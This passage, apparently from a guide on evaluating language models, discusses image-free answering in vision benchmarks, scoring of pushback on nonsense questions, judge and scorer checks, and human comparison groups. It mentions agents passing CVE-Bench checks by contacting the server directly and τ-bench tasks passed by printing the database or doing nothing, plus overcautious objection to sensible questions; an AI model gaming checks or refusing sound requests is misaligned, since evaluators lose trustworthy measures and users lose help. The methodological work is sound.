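Burgess and colleagues defend MicroVQA against the charge that it doesn't test vision. They distinguish three reasons why a model might answer correctly without an image, using the example of a question about the colour of the grass in a picture of a field. The question may give the answer away ("What color is the green grass?"), the wrong options may be silly, such as pink, or the model may make a sensible guess, because grass is usually green. The first two are faults in the question, but in the third case the image is still needed to be sure, because the grass could be brown.

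They argue that RefineBot mostly removed the first two kinds of fault, but they base this on reading examples, not on a count. Three experts also examined 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and found that half came from misreading the image. The questions that models get wrong may therefore require vision, even if many of those they get right don't.

This is a fair defence of the questions, but a correct guess that the grass is green is still no evidence that the model can see. Whether the guess counts in the model's favour depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A doctor who suspects a diagnosis from the patient's age and symptoms before opening the scan is doing the job well, but the same inference is a confound in a study meant to measure how well a model reads scans.

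How much a model can infer without the withheld material also varies widely between domains. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points. An average over a mixed benchmark would hide this variation, so an evaluator should report the gain for each domain.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes*, a follow-up to *Mirage* from June, that answering without the image involves two distinct processes. In one, which they call textual bias, the model works out the answer from the words and ignores the image. In the other, the words are not enough, and the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. If they are right, rewriting the questions can prevent only the first.

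To measure how much the words contribute, they compare the probability of the right answer, a*, given the question Q, with its probability under the empty prompt "What is the answer?", written Q∅:

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) uses the same idea as the "N/A" correction, with an empty prompt as the baseline. For Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, the average PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the question text made the right answer more probable. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text made the right answer less probable, yet the model still often answered as though it had an image.

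The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize mirages from the internal activity of Ovis and a larger model, Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model objected when the image was missing. On VQA-RAD, probes that used only the activity recorded with the image present were 72–75% accurate in the main comparison, where chance was 50%. Probes that used the difference between the activity with and without the image reached 96–97%.

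The higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may only be detecting the model's objection. The difference includes the model's activity while it responds without the image, and the label depends on whether it objected in that same response. The 72–75% is better evidence, since a classifier given only the text of the responses reached just 59–62%. The labels are still uncertain, because a model that gives the same answer twice may still have used the image the second time, if the image agreed with the text.

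Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two processes as a hypothesis and say that confirming it would require intervening on the models' internal activity. They had to leave MicroVQA out of the main results because the models' responses flagged the missing images too rarely to provide enough training examples.

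## Scoring the answers to nonsense and testing the scorer

Every control condition described so far can produce a reply that the scoring rule doesn't cover. A model asked to rate a nonsense sentence or describe a missing X-ray may object that the request makes no sense. When it does this instead of answering, the reply is pushback, and the evaluator has to decide how to count it before calculating a nonsense baseline.

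Suppose the literary critic has to rate "A toasted verb never rents out the whole elbow" from 1 to 7. Its answer could take one of four forms:

| Form | Example | Problem for the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback | "These words don't add up to a thought, so I can't rate them." | There is no number |
| Hedge | "I can't make much sense of this, but it has a nice rhythm. 4." | The comment and the number disagree |
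| Invented reading | "An overused word buys no elbow room. 5." | The reading may be clever or far-fetched |
| Plain answer | "5" | Nothing shows whether the model noticed a problem |

The evaluator should record whether each answer objects to the sentence and what number it gives, if any. An answer that objects but still gives a 4 then counts as an objection and as a 4 in the average. An answer that invents a meaning for the sentence is harder to judge. If the people who screened the sentence found no meaning in it, a 5 counts against the model, but the evaluator should read some of these interpretations in case they missed a good one.

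### Zero, missing or correct

Suppose the critic gives 50 aphorisms an average of 6. It objects to 30 of 50 nonsense sentences without giving a number and rates the other 20, with five 2s, five 4s and ten 5s. The evaluator also counts how often the critic handles nonsense correctly, which means giving it a 1 or a 2. The results depend heavily on how the 30 objections count:

| Pushback counts as | Average rating of nonsense | Contrast with aphorisms | Nonsense handled correctly |
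|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.6 | 4.4 | 10% |
| Missing | 4.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Correct (a rating of 1) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 70% |

Counting the critic's objections to nonsense as zero produces both its best contrast and its worst success rate from the same answers. This exaggerates the contrast because zero isn't on the scale, and it lowers the success rate by treating a sensible objection as a failure.

Leaving out the objections probably biases the average, because the model is likely to object to the most obvious nonsense. The average of 4 would then come from the 20 sentences that seemed most meaningful. The problem gets worse when the evaluator compares roles. If the critic rates all 50 sentences and the model without a role rates only 20, their averages cover different sets of sentences. The evaluator can compare the two on the sentences that both rated, and also report how often each objected.

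Counting pushback as a 1 is usually the best choice for a test of meaning, because a nonsense sentence deserves the lowest rating. This assumes that the model is objecting to the sentence itself. A model may also refuse for other reasons, such as a general reluctance to judge writing, and those refusals should not count as a 1.

The choice matters less when there are few such answers. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), which tests models on alerts from the US National Weather Service, had three failed answers among 69 alert cases. The false-reassurance rate was zero both for the 66 remaining answers and for all 69, though including the failed answers added a 4.3% rate of giving no guidance. Publishing both versions takes one extra sentence and shows readers that the decision did not change the false-reassurance rate.

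An evaluator can also avoid the problem by adding an instruction such as "If a sentence has no meaning, rate it 1". But this changes the test, as the instruction to guess did when Asadi and colleagues withheld images. In the weather study, a model with a neutral prompt reported some level of danger in 28 of 32 cases where the right severity was "none". Adding one sentence about how to treat such cases cut this to 10 of 32. Removing the same sentence from a fuller prompt raised false alarms only from zero to one, presumably because the rest of that prompt had the same effect. A test with such an instruction shows how the model handles nonsense after a warning, so an evaluator who wants to know whether it recognizes nonsense without one needs to leave the instruction out.

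### A test that offers "nonsense" as an answer

In *The Two Word Test*, Riccardi and Desai (2023) avoided the coding problem by making "nonsense" one of the permitted answers. Their items are pairs of nouns, such as "baby boy" and "goat sky", taken from an earlier study. That study combined 500 common nouns, looked for the combinations in a large collection of text, and reversed the order of meaningful pairs to make nonsense.

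In that study, 150 people rated the pairs from 0 (makes no sense) to 4 (makes complete sense). Riccardi and Desai dropped 392 pairs with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.5, which left 1,768. (They describe these as 977 nonsense and 761 meaningful pairs, which adds up to only 1,738.)

Riccardi and Desai gave the pairs to the versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard available in April 2023. Under the original instructions, the models rarely gave ratings of 1 or 3, the only two without an example. Riccardi and Desai added examples for both, but the models still rated most pairs 2 or 3, while the human averages clustered towards the ends of the scale. They counted a model's rating as a failure if it had less than a 5% probability of coming from the distribution of human ratings for that pair.

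In a second version, the models answered only "makes sense" or "nonsense". The table includes d′, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of pair. A d′ of 0 is chance, and anything above 4 is close to perfect.

| Model | Rating failures, all pairs | Rating failures, 868 clearest pairs | d′, all pairs | d′, 868 clearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 42.7% | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
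| GPT-3.5 | 49.3% | 62.4% | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4 | 23.4% | 23.2% | 1.79 | 2.58 |

Bard and GPT-3.5 failed more often on the pairs that people found clearest. When nearly everyone gives a pair a 0 or a 4, a cautious 2 falls outside the human range. All three models did better on the clearest pairs in the yes-or-no version, so the failure rates partly reflect how the models used the scale.

GPT-3.5 tended to label nonsense as meaningful, and nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over the other two models came from identifying nonsense correctly. Riccardi and Desai could establish this only because the test contains both meaningful and nonsense pairs. A model that labeled every pair as nonsense would have been right about all the nonsense pairs but would have had a d′ of 0.

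These scores are from 2023 and don't show how current models would perform. The design is still useful, particularly because reversing a pair keeps both words but removes most of the meaning.

### BullshitBench and its three judges

BullshitBench uses open questions, so its scoring must handle all four forms of answer. Its author is Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes. The second version has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real terminology and 13 techniques to make nonsense look legitimate.

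Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge every answer. Green means clear pushback, amber means that the answer flags a problem but still engages with the premise, and red means that it treats the question as valid. Arena reports that the judges agree roughly 80% of the time and that clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% over 88 configurations, many of them the same model at different reasoning settings. Some of the results were:

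| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

The newest models in Arena's results are GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, so the table is a snapshot and not a current ranking.

It's also unclear whether all the questions are nonsense. In a conference talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) discusses a question about how often programmers deploy new code: after controlling for the age of the project and the size of its files, how much of the variation comes from the code's indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names? Claude Sonnet answered that nobody can meaningfully measure this. Gemini conceded that the question doesn't strictly make sense, but added that both features are strong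 proxies for a team's engineering culture.

Gostev considers Gemini's addition wrong, but an analyst with data on a few thousand projects could run this regression and might well find a correlation, since habits of style differ between programming languages and companies. The question is silly, and a correlation wouldn't establish a cause, but the question isn't meaningless. BullshitBench would benefit from the human screening that nonsense sentences need, ideally by people who work in each field.

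Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a blogger's critique, reanalyses 8,000 of the published answers and argues that the benchmark confuses noticing nonsense with refusing to engage with it. The grading instructions require a 0, the lowest of three marks, for an answer that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers the question. An invented reading therefore scores the same as a plain answer, even if the model first points out the problem. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this answer a 0.

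A search found phrases such as "not a real concept" in about 6% of the red answers (194 of 3,242). Ashita Orbis first reported 25%, but that figure included words like "metaphor", which were more common in red answers than in green ones. Nobody has checked the 6% by hand.

Rescoring those answers from 0 to 1 on the 0-to-2 scale raised DeepSeek's average from 0.43 to 0.48 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. Even the broad search, which Ashita Orbis treats as an upper bound, raised Google's average only to 0.83 and Anthropic's to 1.38. The coding rule therefore affects the scores but doesn't explain Claude's lead.

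When Gostev read GPT-5.4's reasoning, he often found one line that questioned the premise, followed by 20 paragraphs of trying to solve the problem anyway. This suggests that a model can notice a problem without objecting, so an evaluator can't infer from a lack of pushback that the model noticed nothing. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) is about the same gap between recognizing that a question is unanswerable and declining to answer it. But what the model noticed makes little difference to a user who comes away believing in fiduciary intensity, and Ashita Orbis accepts this as a good reason to score only what the user sees.

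The judges disagree most about hedges. Gemini marked 5.2% of answers amber, compared with 22.3% for Claude and 19.3% for GPT. All three gave the same mark 70% of the time, which is lower than Arena's figure, probably because Arena defines agreement more loosely. GPT-5.2 scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. The Claude judge was slightly harsher on Anthropic's models than the others were, so favouritism by that judge doesn't explain those models' lead. Gostev read answers himself and concluded that the model judges work, but he doesn't report how often he agreed with them.

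### Reasoning and the tendency to answer anyway

More reasoning doesn't reliably increase pushback. In Ashita Orbis's 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels, more reasoning helped in eight cases, hurt in eleven and made no significant difference in six. Arena suggests that training a model to reason teaches it to solve whatever problem it receives.

Another explanation, from Ashita Orbis, is that reasoning makes many models write longer answers, and the judges have to consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback. Changes in length and score correlate, but only moderately (r = −0.38). The correlation also fits Arena's explanation, because a model that accepts the premise has more to write about. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by capping answer length and checking whether reasoning still lowers the score.

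*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that the effect isn't just a matter of length on one benchmark. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, for example because the answer is unknown, the question is underspecified or its premise is false. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields it targets.

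A carefully written system prompt made the models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. So in a nonsense baseline, two versions of one model can object at different rates because of their training or system prompt, even if they judge meaning equally well. An evaluator comparing them has to keep the objection rate separate from the ratings.

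### The missing sensible questions

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are supposed to be nonsense. A program that replied "That question makes no sense" every time would presumably score close to 100%, ahead of every model in the ranking. A model that objects to most questions, sensible or not, would also do well. If one model objects to 91% of nonsense questions and 2% of sensible ones, and another objects to 91% of both, they get the same score on BullshitBench.

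The control is a set of matched sensible questions. For the question about deployment, the evaluator could replace only indentation style and variable names with the number of automated tests and the size of the team. The new question is equally long and technical, but a model should answer it. No one appears to have published such a set for BullshitBench.

Researchers have run this control on questions with false premises, which are similar to nonsense. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models detect faulty premises in requests for recommendations. In one experiment, eleven models each answered 400 pairs of requests, identical in context except that one request in each pair had a faulty premise. The models detected 2,176 of the 4,400 faulty premises (49.45%) and wrongly objected to only 24 of the 4,400 sound requests (0.55%). They handled both requests correctly in 2,158 pairs, which a general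 tendency to object can't explain.

*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) reports a similar figure for conversations about images. Models corrected the user in about 1% of turns where the premise was right.

These results suggest that models rarely object to good questions by default, so the BullshitBench ranking may well hold up under the control. But this isn't certain, because the models at the top of BullshitBench object far more often than the average model in *RPCBench*, and a developer may have achieved this by making the model more suspicious of everything.

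*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that kind of trade-off on four benchmarks. Methods that helped models reject false premises consistently lowered their accuracy on questions with true premises. Overall accuracy fell on a realistic mix of the two. The main cause was the fact-checking step, which often rejected premises it couldn't verify. Including sensible questions in a benchmark like BullshitBench becomes more important as developers increasingly use it as a target.

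The sensible items need screening too. FalseQA, a public dataset, has 687 answerable and 687 unanswerable questions. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports that, during cleaning, "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" turned up in both halves. A model that treated the two copies alike would have been marked wrong on one of them. The paper rewrites the answerable copy but still doesn't treat the repaired dataset as a clean benchmark.

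### When the items look normal

A model could object to every nonsense item, accept every sensible one and still rely on a surface cue for its ratings. For example, the critic might first reject sentences whose words clash, then rate the rest by how poetic they sound. Its rejection of the toasted verb would look like evidence that it responds to meaning, even though its 6 for "A borrowed coat never keeps out the whole winter" would come entirely from style.

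Checking whether the model pushes back on nonsense tests only the first step. To test the second, the evaluator can have the model rate a flat-prose version of an aphorism and a well-phrased sentence that expresses a trivial thought ("A closed door is never an open one"). If the trivial sentence gets the higher rating, the model is rating style, even if it reliably rejects the toasted verb.

The Two Word Test has a similar gap. Its meaningful pairs are phrases that people write, and most of the reversed ones probably aren't, so a model could sort them by familiarity without combining the two words' meanings. New pairs that make sense but rarely occur, such as "giraffe scarf", would help to distinguish familiarity from the ability to combine meanings.

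A model may also recognize the test, as Gemini 3 Pro may have done when Asadi and colleagues named the benchmark in its prompt. This is a particular risk for BullshitBench because its questions and thousands of graded answers are public, so they can end up in training data even if a developer doesn't intend to train on them. An evaluator who uses a published set of nonsense questions should write a few dozen new ones with the same techniques and check that the pushback rate is similar on both sets.

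### The agent that did nothing

The scorer also needs a control check. The evaluator submits answers that deserve no credit, such as empty or irrelevant ones, and sees what score they get. In one well-known case, an agent that did nothing scored higher than a leading model.

An agent is a model that can act through software tools. In the benchmark τ-bench, agents act as customer service staff at an airline or a shop. A second model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. At the end of the conversation, the scorer compares the database with the state it should be in.

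Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, so the scorer marks both as successes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. (This is a different group from the one that simulated medical professionals.) The do-nothing agent therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. In slides for a talk on the work, Zhu also gives 35% for o3-mini-high, a reasoning model.

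The airline set has 50 tasks, so the do-nothing agent passes 19. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, GPT-4.1 scored 16%, or eight tasks if the leaderboard used the full set. Even if all eight were impossible requests, GPT-4.1 failed at least eleven tasks that it would have passed by doing nothing. The most likely reason is that it changed something it should have left alone.

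This also means that the evaluator can't simply subtract 38% as a baseline, as they could with the chance score on a multiple-choice test, because an agent that tries to help can lose those points. Separate scores for possible and impossible requests are more informative. The do-nothing agent would get 0% on the possible requests and 100% on the impossible ones.

The published repairs mostly remove or correct faulty tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and drops those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions or requests for dates in the past. Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the maintainers now describe the original tasks as outdated and that the 2026 version, τ³-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes, some of which removed incorrect expected actions and impossible constraints.

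Such fixes don't necessarily close the loophole, because it comes from the scoring rule. If the correct response to a task is to refuse and the scorer checks only the final database, an agent can pass that task by doing nothing. Running the do-nothing agent on the repaired tasks would take almost no effort and would show how much of the 38% remains.

One way to close the loophole is to check the agent's log too, and give credit only if the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it refused. Another is to pair each impossible request with a possible one, such as the same customer asking for the same refund on a refundable ticket, and give credit only for getting both right. Both the do-nothing agent and an agent that grants every refund would then score zero on the pairs. The possible requests serve the same purpose as matched sensible questions, a control that BullshitBench lacks.

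Zhu, Jin and colleagues repaired another benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which agents try to exploit security flaws in web applications. One attack is to make the application contact a forbidden outside server, but the scorer checked only whether anything had contacted that server. In trial runs, agents passed this check so consistently that the researchers suspected a fault. The agents could contact the server directly, without attacking the application. Blocking that route lowered their success rates by 10%. Another check counted an attack as successful if a delay command appeared in the database log, even if the database had not executed it. This flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

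### Dummy answers for a scorer

An evaluator can test any scorer, including a model acting as judge, with a small set of dummy answers:

| Dummy answer | Score it deserves on nonsense | Score it deserves on a sensible item | Known or likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty reply | None | None | In WebArena, a test of agents on websites, the model judge accepts it for tasks that have no answer |
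| "This makes no sense", every time | Full, or nearly | None | A test made only of nonsense rewards it |
| Everything that could be the answer | None | None | On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent passes by printing the whole database |
| A fluent answer to another question | None | None | A judge may reward the confident tone |

For BullshitBench, the second row would take only 300 judgments, one from each judge on each question. If the judges gave the stock objection full marks even when it didn't identify what was wrong with the question, the evaluator could require a specific explanation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* recommends testing a model judge's accuracy and consistency in pilot experiments before relying on it, and providing evidence that it agrees with people.

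Simple scripts need testing too. A script might take the first number in the critic's reply as the rating. If the critic writes "On a scale of 1 to 7, I can't rate this", the script records a 1. If it writes "None of these 9 words belong together", the script records a 9, which isn't on the scale. The first error is more dangerous because the rating looks plausible, so the evaluator counts pushback as a 1 without deciding to. Running a few dozen replies of each form through the script and comparing its output with ratings read by hand will usually catch both errors.

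## Choosing and running a human comparison group

Even a reliable scorer's ratings are hard to judge on their own. Suppose the literary critic gives aphorisms an average of 6 and nonsense an average of 2.2. If ordinary readers give the same aphorisms a 4.5, the critic is too generous, even though the ratings look sensible. An evaluator can find this out only by having people take the same test. Guessing how people would do is risky, because they can surprise the evaluator, as they did when they performed well with irrelevant instructions in Webson and Pavlick's study.

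### Experts or non-experts

Whom to recruit depends on the claim being tested. Testing non-experts shows whether ordinary language ability is enough for a good score. Comparing them with experts shows whether specialist knowledge raises the score, and therefore whether the items measure expertise.

On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, experts in the relevant field scored about 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access scored about 34%. With four options per question, chance is 25%. The gap of about 31 points is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge, because the non-experts couldn't make up for lacking it by searching the web. A model that scores 60% has therefore done something the non-experts couldn't, although it may have done so by remembering the questions. If the non-experts had also scored 60%, the model's score would show little more than an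 ability to read and search.

Any fluent readers can serve as the comparison group for a claim that the model can tell meaningful sentences from nonsense. If the claim is that the model judges aphorisms as well as a trained critic does, the evaluator has to recruit trained critics.

In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023), GPT-4 and a group of college students interpreted metaphors from Serbian poetry, translated into English so that the model was unlikely to have seen them. Judges who didn't know that a model was involved rated GPT-4's interpretations above the students'. This is evidence that GPT-4 can outdo students, who may not have tried very hard, but not that it can outdo people who study poetry.

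The researchers also reversed some of the metaphors. Both GPT-4 and the students showed signs of assuming that the writer meant something sensible. Without the students' responses for comparison, an evaluator might have concluded that GPT-4 interpreted the reversed metaphors because it failed to notice that something was wrong with them.

Experts and non-experts can answer the same grammar test item differently. For example, a test sentence that begins "The game that the child who the lawnmower had startled…" counts as grammatical, but a strict reader would insist on "whom". In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) therefore compared ChatGPT with each group separately on 148 linguistic phenomena.

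The prompt can also determine which group the model resembles. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o can agree with either naive or expert grammar judgments, depending on how the prompt frames the question. An evaluator who tells the model to answer as a linguist and then compares it with laypeople may be measuring only the difference between linguists and laypeople.

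### Recruitment and numbers

Most of the studies in this section recruited people online. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) recruited 80 native English speakers through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and asked them to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Each person made 100 judgments, for a total of 8,000.

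That total makes the human group look larger than it was. The test covered eight grammatical phenomena, and each person saw sentences for only one, so the human result for each phenomenon comes from ten people. If one of them was careless or spoke an unusual dialect, that affects a tenth of the data for that phenomenon, however many sentences each person judged.

For a single question that each person answers once, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

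margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion of people who would answer correctly and n is the number of participants. If p is 80%, the margin is about 25 points with ten people, 11 points with 50, 8 points with 100 and 4 points with 400. Averaging over many questions reduces the margin, but less than the number of answers suggests, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

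*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines used in AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites that review and describes small samples as a frequent problem. It recommends a power calculation, which estimates before the study how many people it needs to detect a difference of a given size.

The comparison also depends on where participants are recruited. Experts from a single research group may share blind spots, and calling someone an "expert" can mislead if their field has little to do with the questions. Crowdworkers who take part in many language studies may already know the task, as some participants in Webson and colleagues' study might have.

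### Giving people the same test

People and models should receive the same items in the same format. This is difficult when the human scores come from another study, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with people's. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications. Gemini outperformed the experts on three tests and possibly matched them on the other three.

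On one of the six, a test of troubleshooting in virology, the experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to select only one. The experts' harder format can lower scores considerably. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when choosing a single option on an early version of the test, but 35% and 44% respectively when they had to find all the correct ones. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch, but it makes the comparison on that test unreliable.

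People and models should also get the same instructions. In the grammar study, people saw the same question as the models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", plus a line about which key to press. If a pilot shows that people need a longer explanation, the evaluator should add it to the model's prompt as well.

Pay and time affect how hard people try. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group produces an artificially low human score, which makes the model look more capable. In their invented example of good practice, experts receive $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 to $200 for scoring above certain thresholds. Such a bonus works only when the questions have right answers. A bonus for rating aphorisms "correctly" would encourage people to guess what the evaluator wants, so a fair flat rate is better for that task.

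A short time limit can also lower the human score. The biologists in the MicroVQA study had up to three minutes per question and might have scored higher than 50.3% with more time. A time limit is reasonable if the claim is about people working at that speed, but a higher model score then doesn't show that the model is better than biologists at their best.

The evaluator should also give people and the model the same access to tools. If people can search the web and the model can't, a human advantage may come from the search engine. Both should have search if the evaluator wants to measure how well they find information, and neither should if the evaluator wants to measure how well they answer from memory.

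### Practice that only the people had

Unequal practice can reverse the result of a comparison. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) re-examined experiments in which people had seemed better than models at sentences with one clause nested inside another. In "The doctors that the bicyclists by the tree visit are old", the verb "visit" has to agree with "bicyclists", not with "doctors" or "tree". In the hardest version, that noun is singular and the other two are plural, as in "The doctors that the bicyclist by the trees visits are old". Earlier models had done worse than chance on this version.

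The people started each session with 40 practice trials covering every type of sentence, and received feedback after every answer. The models received only the beginning of a test sentence.

Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, two correct example sentences before each test item, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." The examples were simpler than the test sentences and used different nouns and verbs. With no examples, Chinchilla did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. With two, it made fewer errors than the people in every condition, and with eight, its error rate stayed below 10% in all of them. Given the same examples, a model a tenth of its size also beat the human results.

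To test whether the examples helped by giving the model a nested pattern to copy, Lampinen instead used eight sentences with several nouns and verbs but no nesting. Chinchilla still did much better than people on the hardest sentences, though nested examples helped a little more. The examples therefore seem to have worked mostly by indicating what kind of text would follow. Lampinen compares testing a model without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. Models learn from internet text that includes jokes and hurried forum posts, so without context an ungrammatical continuation may be a reasonable prediction.

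He also reanalysed the human data. People were not clearly better than chance when they first met the hardest sentences after their training. They may have improved during the experiment, but the evidence is inconclusive (p = 0.063) because only 55 people finished and each saw the hardest structure five times.

The tests still weren't identical. People read Italian sentences and could report an error up to the end of the sentence, while the models chose the next verb in English. It is therefore less certain that Chinchilla outperforms people than that the original comparison failed. A prompt of two easy sentences was enough to overturn the original result.

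If people receive examples, the model should receive some too. Lampinen notes that if researchers improve the human training materials through pilot studies, they may also need to optimize the prompt. But an evaluator who tries hundreds of prompts might keep one that scored best by chance. It is safer to choose the prompt on practice items and use different items for the comparison.

### The dispute over grammar judgments

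Dentella, Günther and Leivada's grammar study led to an argument about what equal treatment means. They tested three OpenAI models (two versions of GPT-3, and ChatGPT) on 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They presented each sentence to each model ten times. Overall accuracy was between 55.6% and 59.0%, compared with 50% for chance.

The models strongly tended to say yes. One version of GPT-3 called 89.1% of the sentences grammatical, so it was nearly perfect on the grammatical half and very poor on the ungrammatical half. People and models did not differ significantly on grammatical sentences, but people were far more accurate on ungrammatical ones and changed their answers less often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models should not serve as theories of human language.

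Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reached the opposite conclusion by using the same sentences with a different measure. They arranged the sentences in minimal pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and a close but ungrammatical variant, and checked which one the model assigned the higher probability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarizes the result as perfect or nearly perfect performance on most of the phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, the kind of nesting that Lampinen studied, where people were near chance as well. The differences in probability also strongly predicted people's judgments.

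In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that this method applies different standards to people and models, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models had the benefit of a comparison. The researchers looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one version of GPT-3 and 58% for the other, about as poor as the models' prompted judgments.

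They are right that the two tasks differ, and people can't report the probability of a sentence. But their own test has a serious weakness, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how rare its words are. A long grammatical sentence about an ancient manuscript will usually be less probable than a short ungrammatical one about an apple. A single cut-off will therefore separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences badly, even for a model that always assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Comparing matched sentences removes most of this problem.

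The two sides are mainly testing different claims. Asking a model about grammar is the right way to test whether it can answer such questions as reliably as a person, and these three models failed that test. Minimal pairs are better evidence of whether a model has learned the patterns that distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the models did well on them. The comparison still lacks a human group that sees both sentences and chooses between them, which would give people the advantage that the models had.

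Hu and colleagues also asked newer models for direct judgments, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the human group. The Dentella group objected that some odd replies had been counted as correct, such as one in which the model wrote a new sentence and then added the letter for "correct". Counting those replies as errors puts people back ahead of the two older models, but not the two newer ones. The test sentences were online by then, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

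People in the original study also had an advantage because each of them saw the same ten sentences about a single phenomenon ten times, and their accuracy improved with repetition. A model that answers every prompt in a new session gets no such practice, so the closest human equivalent is each person's first answer to each sentence.

### Four hundred people and forty simple questions

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, asked what sentences meant. This avoided the objection that judging grammar is an unusual skill, which a model could lack while still understanding language. In a typical item, the reader is told that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asked whether Mary deceived Lucy.

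They gave 40 such questions to seven models and 400 people. Each person answered 20 of the questions three times, and half the people had to answer in one word. The models were at chance as a group, but GPT-4 scored 83%, Falcon and Llama 2 scored 66%, and some others did no better than guessing. People were mostly accurate with or without the one-word instruction, while the models did better with it.

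Goldberg and colleagues repeated the test with new participants, both with and without the chance to reread the statement after seeing the question. The original study had allowed rereading. Without it, people were significantly less accurate and scored below Falcon, a model that had seemed much weaker than people.

The original condition, which let people reread, is the better match for testing whether a model understands a written text as well as a reader does, because a model can also draw on the whole prompt while it answers. Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, since listeners can't replay a sentence, and this is a fair point about everyday comprehension. Their version is also valuable because it shows that part of the human advantage came from being able to check the text, and that a fall in accuracy doesn't have to mean a failure to understand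 language.

Some of the disagreement is about the answer key. In one item, respondents read that Donna was kissed by Molly and then decide whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, but many people think of a kiss as mutual. Goldberg and colleagues found that both people and models had particular trouble with such verbs. If a large share of attentive people give the same "wrong" answer, the evaluator should reconsider the item before counting it against a model.

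The two groups also disagree about the scoring of long answers. Dentella and colleagues say they scored unclear answers in the models' favor, for example by accepting an answer that contained no clear error but never stated the right answer. Goldberg and colleagues recoded the open-ended responses and concluded that the original study had underestimated the models. It would help if scorers didn't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer, although they can often recognize a model's answer by its length.

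### People need the control conditions too

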